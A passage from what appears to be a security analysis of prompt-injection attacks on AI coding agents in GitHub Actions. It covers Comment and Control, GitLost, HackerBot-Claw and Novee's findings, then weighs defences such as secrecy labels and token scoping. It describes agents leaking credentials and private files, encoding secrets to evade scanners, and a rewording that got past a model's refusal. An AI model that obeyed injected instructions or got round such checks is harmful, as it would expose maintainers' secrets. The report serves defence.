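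According to Elastic Security Labs' *CI/CD pipeline abuse*, an automated campaign called HackerBot-Claw searched public repositories for this mistake in February 2026. It used five techniques, including prompt injection against Claude-based code reviewers. In the worst case, it fully compromised the repository of Trivy, a security scanner from Aqua Security. A later attack through Trivy exposed 33,000 secrets on nearly 7,000 machines. The attackers used tokens that still worked weeks after the original theft, like the leftover token in Cline's case.

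A project can avoid this by building the patch in a job that has no secrets and cannot write to a shared cache. If a privileged job needs the result, it should receive a test report or another file that it reads without executing. A program compiled in the unprivileged job is still the stranger's code, so a release job should build its own copy from source that a maintainer has approved. The same precautions are needed for patches that an agent pushes to a branch inside the repository, where GitHub's protection for outside contributions doesn't apply.

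### How common these weaknesses are

Pillar, Cymulate and Depi describe attacks that worked, at least in part. Their reports don't give the number of failed attempts or resistant products, so nobody can calculate a success rate from them. They also don't show how many real attackers have tried the same methods.

Kaspersky's survey comes closer to measuring frequency, although it covers build pipelines in general. Kaspersky researchers scanned more than 130,000 pipelines in 30,000 of GitHub's most popular repositories, according to IT-Online's *GitHub Actions workflows house potential security issues* (2026). The scan flagged over 250,000 possible mistakes, most of them minor and 0.4% high-risk. Only 10% of the repositories had no alerts. Among 200 high-risk repositories, the researchers found eight with critical flaws that could lead to a supply-chain compromise, or about one in every 3,750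 repositories scanned.

That figure depends on what Kaspersky's rules can detect. A scan of workflow files can find a broad permission or a dangerous trigger, but it can't show which editor extensions a maintainer has installed or what those extensions will run when the maintainer opens an agent's branch.

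## Reported vulnerabilities: artifacts that leak private data

An attacker can steal private data without getting a trusted program to run anything. If the agent can read a secret and its comments are public, the attacker can make the agent put the secret in a comment and then read it there.

### Credentials within the agent's reach

In April 2026, the security researcher Aonan Guan published an attack he calls Comment and Control (*Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft*, 2026). He demonstrated it on three agents that ran in GitHub Actions jobs with credentials on the same machine. He put instructions in a pull request's title or in an issue, and the agent published the credentials on GitHub, so the attack needed no outside server. Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University helped him extend the attack beyond the first agent.

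| Agent | Credentials it could reach | Where they appeared | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | The key for Anthropic's model and the job's GitHub token | A comment on the pull request, and the job's log | Rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10, blocked one command and updated the documentation |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | The key for Google's model | A comment on the issue | Paid a $1,337 bounty |
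| GitHub's Copilot agent | Four credentials held by another process | A file in a pull request | Closed the report, then reopened it and paid $500 |

Anthropic's tool gave the agent a shell and every environment variable in the job. Anthropic told Guan that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", and blocked the command he had used to find the credentials. Guan replied that another command reveals the same data. He recommends listing the few tools an agent may use instead of listing the ones it may not.

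GitHub had added three protections to Copilot, and Guan got past all of them. Copilot removed sensitive variables from the commands the agent ran, but those commands could inspect other processes that still had them. A scanner checked each commit for secrets before the push, but the agent had encoded the credentials so they no longer looked like tokens. A firewall limited the agent's connections, but it had to allow GitHub, where the attacker collected the file. According to Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*, GitHub's March roadmap for Actions included more narrowly scoped secrets and a firewall for outgoing traffic. Narrower secrets would reduce what an agent can steal, but the agent could still send stolen data through GitHub if the firewall allows it.

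Only some repositories that use these agents are exposed. By default, GitHub Actions withholds secrets from pull requests from forks, so the attack through a pull request's title needs a workflow that overrides this default. The attack on Copilot needed someone to assign the issue to Copilot, and Guan hid the instructions in an HTML comment that this person would not see. GitHub now documents that Copilot's input filter removes such comments.

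The agent in Anthropic's tool returned its findings as a JSON artifact, which the tool posted as a comment. This hand-off did not protect the credentials, because the agent could still read them. GitHub Agentic Workflows keeps the model key and write token outside the agent's container, so a compromised agent should find neither. A reviewer with no shell could not have searched for credentials.

### GitLost

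GitLost is an attack on GitHub Agentic Workflows, a system whose design had already taken those credentials away. Noma Security, which sells protection for AI agents, published it on 6 July 2026, less than a month after the system entered public preview. The attack did not have to break the read-only permissions, sandboxed container or validated outputs that GitHub (2026) had listed among the safeguards when it announced the preview.

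Levi's *GitLost* gives four conditions for the attack. The workflow had to start when an issue was assigned, read the issue's title and body, be able to post a comment in reply, and have read access to other repositories in the organisation, including private ones. Noma opened an issue in a public repository, worded as a routine request from a sales executive. An automation assigned the issue, which started the agent. The agent fetched the README files from one public and one private repository and posted both in a public comment. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) adds that the request also covered a third repository, which had no README.

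The model had refused the same instruction when it stood alone. After trying several variations, Levi found a small wording change that made the model comply. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) explains that the model then treated the instruction as a continuation of its existing task.

The write path worked as GitHub had specified. The agent requested one comment of ordinary text on the issue that had started the workflow, and no step in the validation sequence would reject that. A threat detector would also have had little evidence of a leak, since a README doesn't usually reveal whether its repository is private. In the set argument, this comment was always in *E*. The problem was in *S*, the secrets the producer could read, which included private files that the stranger had no right to see. Under the rule that David C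 cites, the agent would have had only the stranger's privileges, so it could have read only public repositories.

Invariant Labs had demonstrated a similar leak in May 2025, according to BeyondMachines' *GitHub AI integration allows attackers to access private repository data* (2025). A malicious issue led a user's AI assistant, connected to GitHub through MCP, to reveal the user's private repositories. Removing the agent's write credentials did not prevent this kind of attack.

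### Whose mistake it was

A new workflow does not have the access GitLost needed. According to GitHub's documentation of its reading tools, an agent can by default read its own repository and all public ones. To read other private repositories, it needs a personal access token or a GitHub App. Someone has to grant that access, so Expert Insights treats GitLost as a case of excessive permissions combined with a model whose refusals could be overcome by prompting.

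But GitHub's defaults made the mistake easier. The `allowed-repos` setting limits what the reading tools can reach, and by default it includes every repository the token can access. GitHub's instructions for creating the token offer the option of "All repositories" instead of specific ones. Suppose the maintainers in the running example want the agent to read crash logs in one private repository. If they create a token for all repositories and leave `allowed-repos` at its default, a stranger can use a bug report to direct the agent to any of the maintainers' private repositories.

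GitHub also applies an integrity filter to public repositories by default, which should hide a stranger's issue from the agent's reading tools. Levi's four conditions don't include the filter. Noma may have turned it off, posted the issue from a trusted account, or used a workflow that put the issue's text directly into the prompt. The number of real workflows exposed depends partly on which of these happened.

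Expert Insights reports that Noma used its own repositories, although Levi writes that Noma "discovered" the vulnerable workflow, which might suggest that it belonged to someone else. None of the accounts from Expert Insights, SiliconANGLE and SecurityWeek (*Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection*) describes a real victim.

GitHub knew that Noma would publish. By then, it had not changed the code or added the documentation warning Noma had proposed about sharing keys between repositories, according to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*. GitHub did not answer questions from The Register. It already knew about the underlying gap. Before the disclosure, its research group, GitHub Next, acknowledged in *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* that the system tracked data from private repositories but could not yet stop it from leaking elsewhere.

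### Threat T8 and the rule on private data

GitHub has since added this kind of leak to its specification as threat T8, private-to-public data exposure. The protection builds on the secrecy labels that GitHub Next describes. Data from a private repository carries a tag with that repository's name, and public data carries none. If *A* is the agent's set of tags and *R* is the set belonging to a resource, then

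- the agent may read the resource only if *R* ⊆ *A*
- the agent may write to the resource only if *A* ⊆ *R*.

An agent allowed to read the private crash logs has *A* = {crash-logs}, and a public issue has *R* = ∅. Since {crash-logs} is not a subset of ∅, the agent can't comment on the issue. The decision doesn't depend on the comment's text, so the attacker gains nothing by encoding or paraphrasing it.

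GitHub's *feat* (2026), a change to the workflow compiler, came on 12 July, six days after Noma's disclosure. It lets a workflow's author turn off two protections that GitHub had already defined for its MCP gateway, the program between the agent and its tools. The first, `forcePublicRepos`, appears to restrict the agent to public repositories. The second checks whether the place the agent writes to is public, and the author can instead exempt only particular tool servers from this check. The text of the change does not mention GitLost, and the timing alone doesn't show that GitHub was responding to Noma.

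In July, strict mode refused only the complete opt-out. By October, according to GitHub's specification, it refused both forms. Outside strict mode, the compiler prints a warning and continues. T8 also covers private data in public job logs, one of the two places where Guan found the credentials from Anthropic's tool.

With the defaults in force, these protections should stop GitLost. There is some doubt, though, because the entry for T8 doesn't define the "private workflows" that enforce the restriction on public outputs. Noma's workflow ran in a public repository and read a private one, so it may not count as private. `forcePublicRepos` seems intended for that case, and repeating Noma's test against the current version would show whether the protections stop the attack.

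The rule would not have stopped Comment and Control. GitHub labels the data that tools return from repositories, but Guan's agents took credentials from the machine they ran on, where nothing was labeled.

### What the rule costs

Some teams want an agent to turn private information into public text. GitHub describes how the developers of Aspire, a set of tools for distributed applications, use Agentic Workflows to document product changes. Over two releases they merged 82 documentation pull requests, a median of 44.8 hours after the product change, and the engineer who built each feature reviewed the text. If a company did this for a product with private source code and public documentation, the rule would block every documentation pull request, because each would describe something the agent had read in private. The company could have the agent draft the text in a private repository and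 let an employee publish it. This might add little work, since the engineers already review the text.

Automatic replies are harder to preserve under the rule. The agent in the running example might search the private crash logs and tell the stranger, "We have seen this crash and will fix it in the next release." This reply may be harmless, but the rule blocks it, as it does a copied README. Costa and colleagues rejected a strict ban on influence from secret data for a similar reason.

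Maintainers could instead let a private agent choose among four replies that they wrote in advance, and have a separate program post the chosen one. The choice carries at most two bits, so an attacker would need at least 60 runs to extract a 120-bit access key. Two bits can still reveal a small secret, such as whether a particular company is a customer. This design would also need an explicit exception to GitHub's rule.

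### Two safe decisions that make a leak

In July 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security described leaks in which a check had approved each command. According to Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, he tested agents in the vendors' own repositories. With Claude Code Action, a pull request's description contained shell commands. The software around the model approved them because they only read data, then posted their output, which contained secrets, on the pull request.

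Meged argues that neither decision was wrong by itself. Letting an agent run a read-only command is reasonable when the result stays in its container, and posting an agent's answer is reasonable when the answer contains nothing private. But the approval covered only integrity, meaning that the command would change nothing. The later step relied on that approval to publish the output, even though it didn't cover confidentiality.

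Anthropic patched each problem Meged reported and paid him for each round. He says every patch showed him where to look next, and that in the last round he recovered secrets without contacting an outside server, writing anything or using the logs. He objects that each patch closed one route while the software kept relying on its earlier approvals, though he doesn't call the patches careless.

His finding on Gemini CLI fits the argument less well, because the flaw was a faulty check rather than two sound checks that combine badly. He used the security configuration that Google recommends for untrusted input, and the program failed to enforce one of that configuration's restrictions when it ran a command. Google gave the advisory covering the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.0.

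Novee works on automated penetration testing, so Meged has a commercial interest in the subject. His article also has too little technical detail for a reader to check his account, though the bounties and Google's advisory support his claim that the flaws were real. He recommends that each component recheck anything before using or publishing it, instead of relying on an earlier approval. GitHub's rule on private data works this way, because it compares the agent's tags with the destination when the agent writes.

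### Why scanning for secrets is a weak backstop

Secret scanners look for text with a recognisable form, such as the prefix that GitHub puts on its tokens. GitHub Actions masks the exact values of secrets that maintainers have registered. Both work well against accidental leaks, such as an agent pasting an error message that contains a token.

ByteByteGo's *The Security Architecture of GitHub Agentic Workflow* explains that GitHub's threat model includes a compromised agent that encodes stolen secrets into a public issue comment. The agent can use a practically unlimited number of encodings. For example, if the attacker and the agent share a numbered list of 2,048 common words, each word carries 11 bits, and 11 words are enough for a 120-bit key. A scanner that searches for token prefixes would miss the key because the comment would contain only English words. Decoding common formats before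 scanning would catch the method Guan used on Copilot, but an attacker can switch to an encoding the scanner doesn't decode.

Private prose usually has no pattern for a scanner to match, even when the agent copies it word for word. A scanner could compare each comment with the text of the organisation's private repositories, which would have caught the README in GitLost, but a reworded summary would pass. "They plan to drop support for the old version in March" could be a leaked decision or a harmless guess, and the wording is the same in both cases.

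| Control | Against Comment and Control | Against GitLost | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep credentials out of the agent's job | Leaves no credentials to steal | No effect, because the agent leaked files | Model calls need a proxy |
| Let the agent read only its own public repository | No effect, because the credentials were on the machine | Leaves no private files to leak | The agent can't consult private projects |
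| Keep agents with private access away from public outputs | No effect unless credentials also carry labels | Blocks the comment | Blocks useful public replies as well |
| Scan outputs for secrets | Copilot's scanner missed the encoded credentials | Finds little to match in a README | Some false alarms |

Limiting what the agent can read is the most dependable of these controls for private files, because it works regardless of what the attacker writes or where the output goes. In Agentic Workflows, maintainers can set `allowed-repos: current`, which limits the reading tools to the workflow's own repository. It is safer to also limit the token's access, because GitHub's servers enforce the token's limits on every request, while the setting works only if the gateway applies it correctly.

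Maintainers can split a task that needs private data between two workflows. One reads strangers' issues and replies in public, but has access only to public repositories. The other reads the crash logs and writes its findings to a private issue. If a finding belongs in public, a maintainer rewrites it for the public issue. The second workflow shouldn't read the stranger's full report, because an injection in the report could still corrupt its findings. A maintainer can give it the error message and version number instead.
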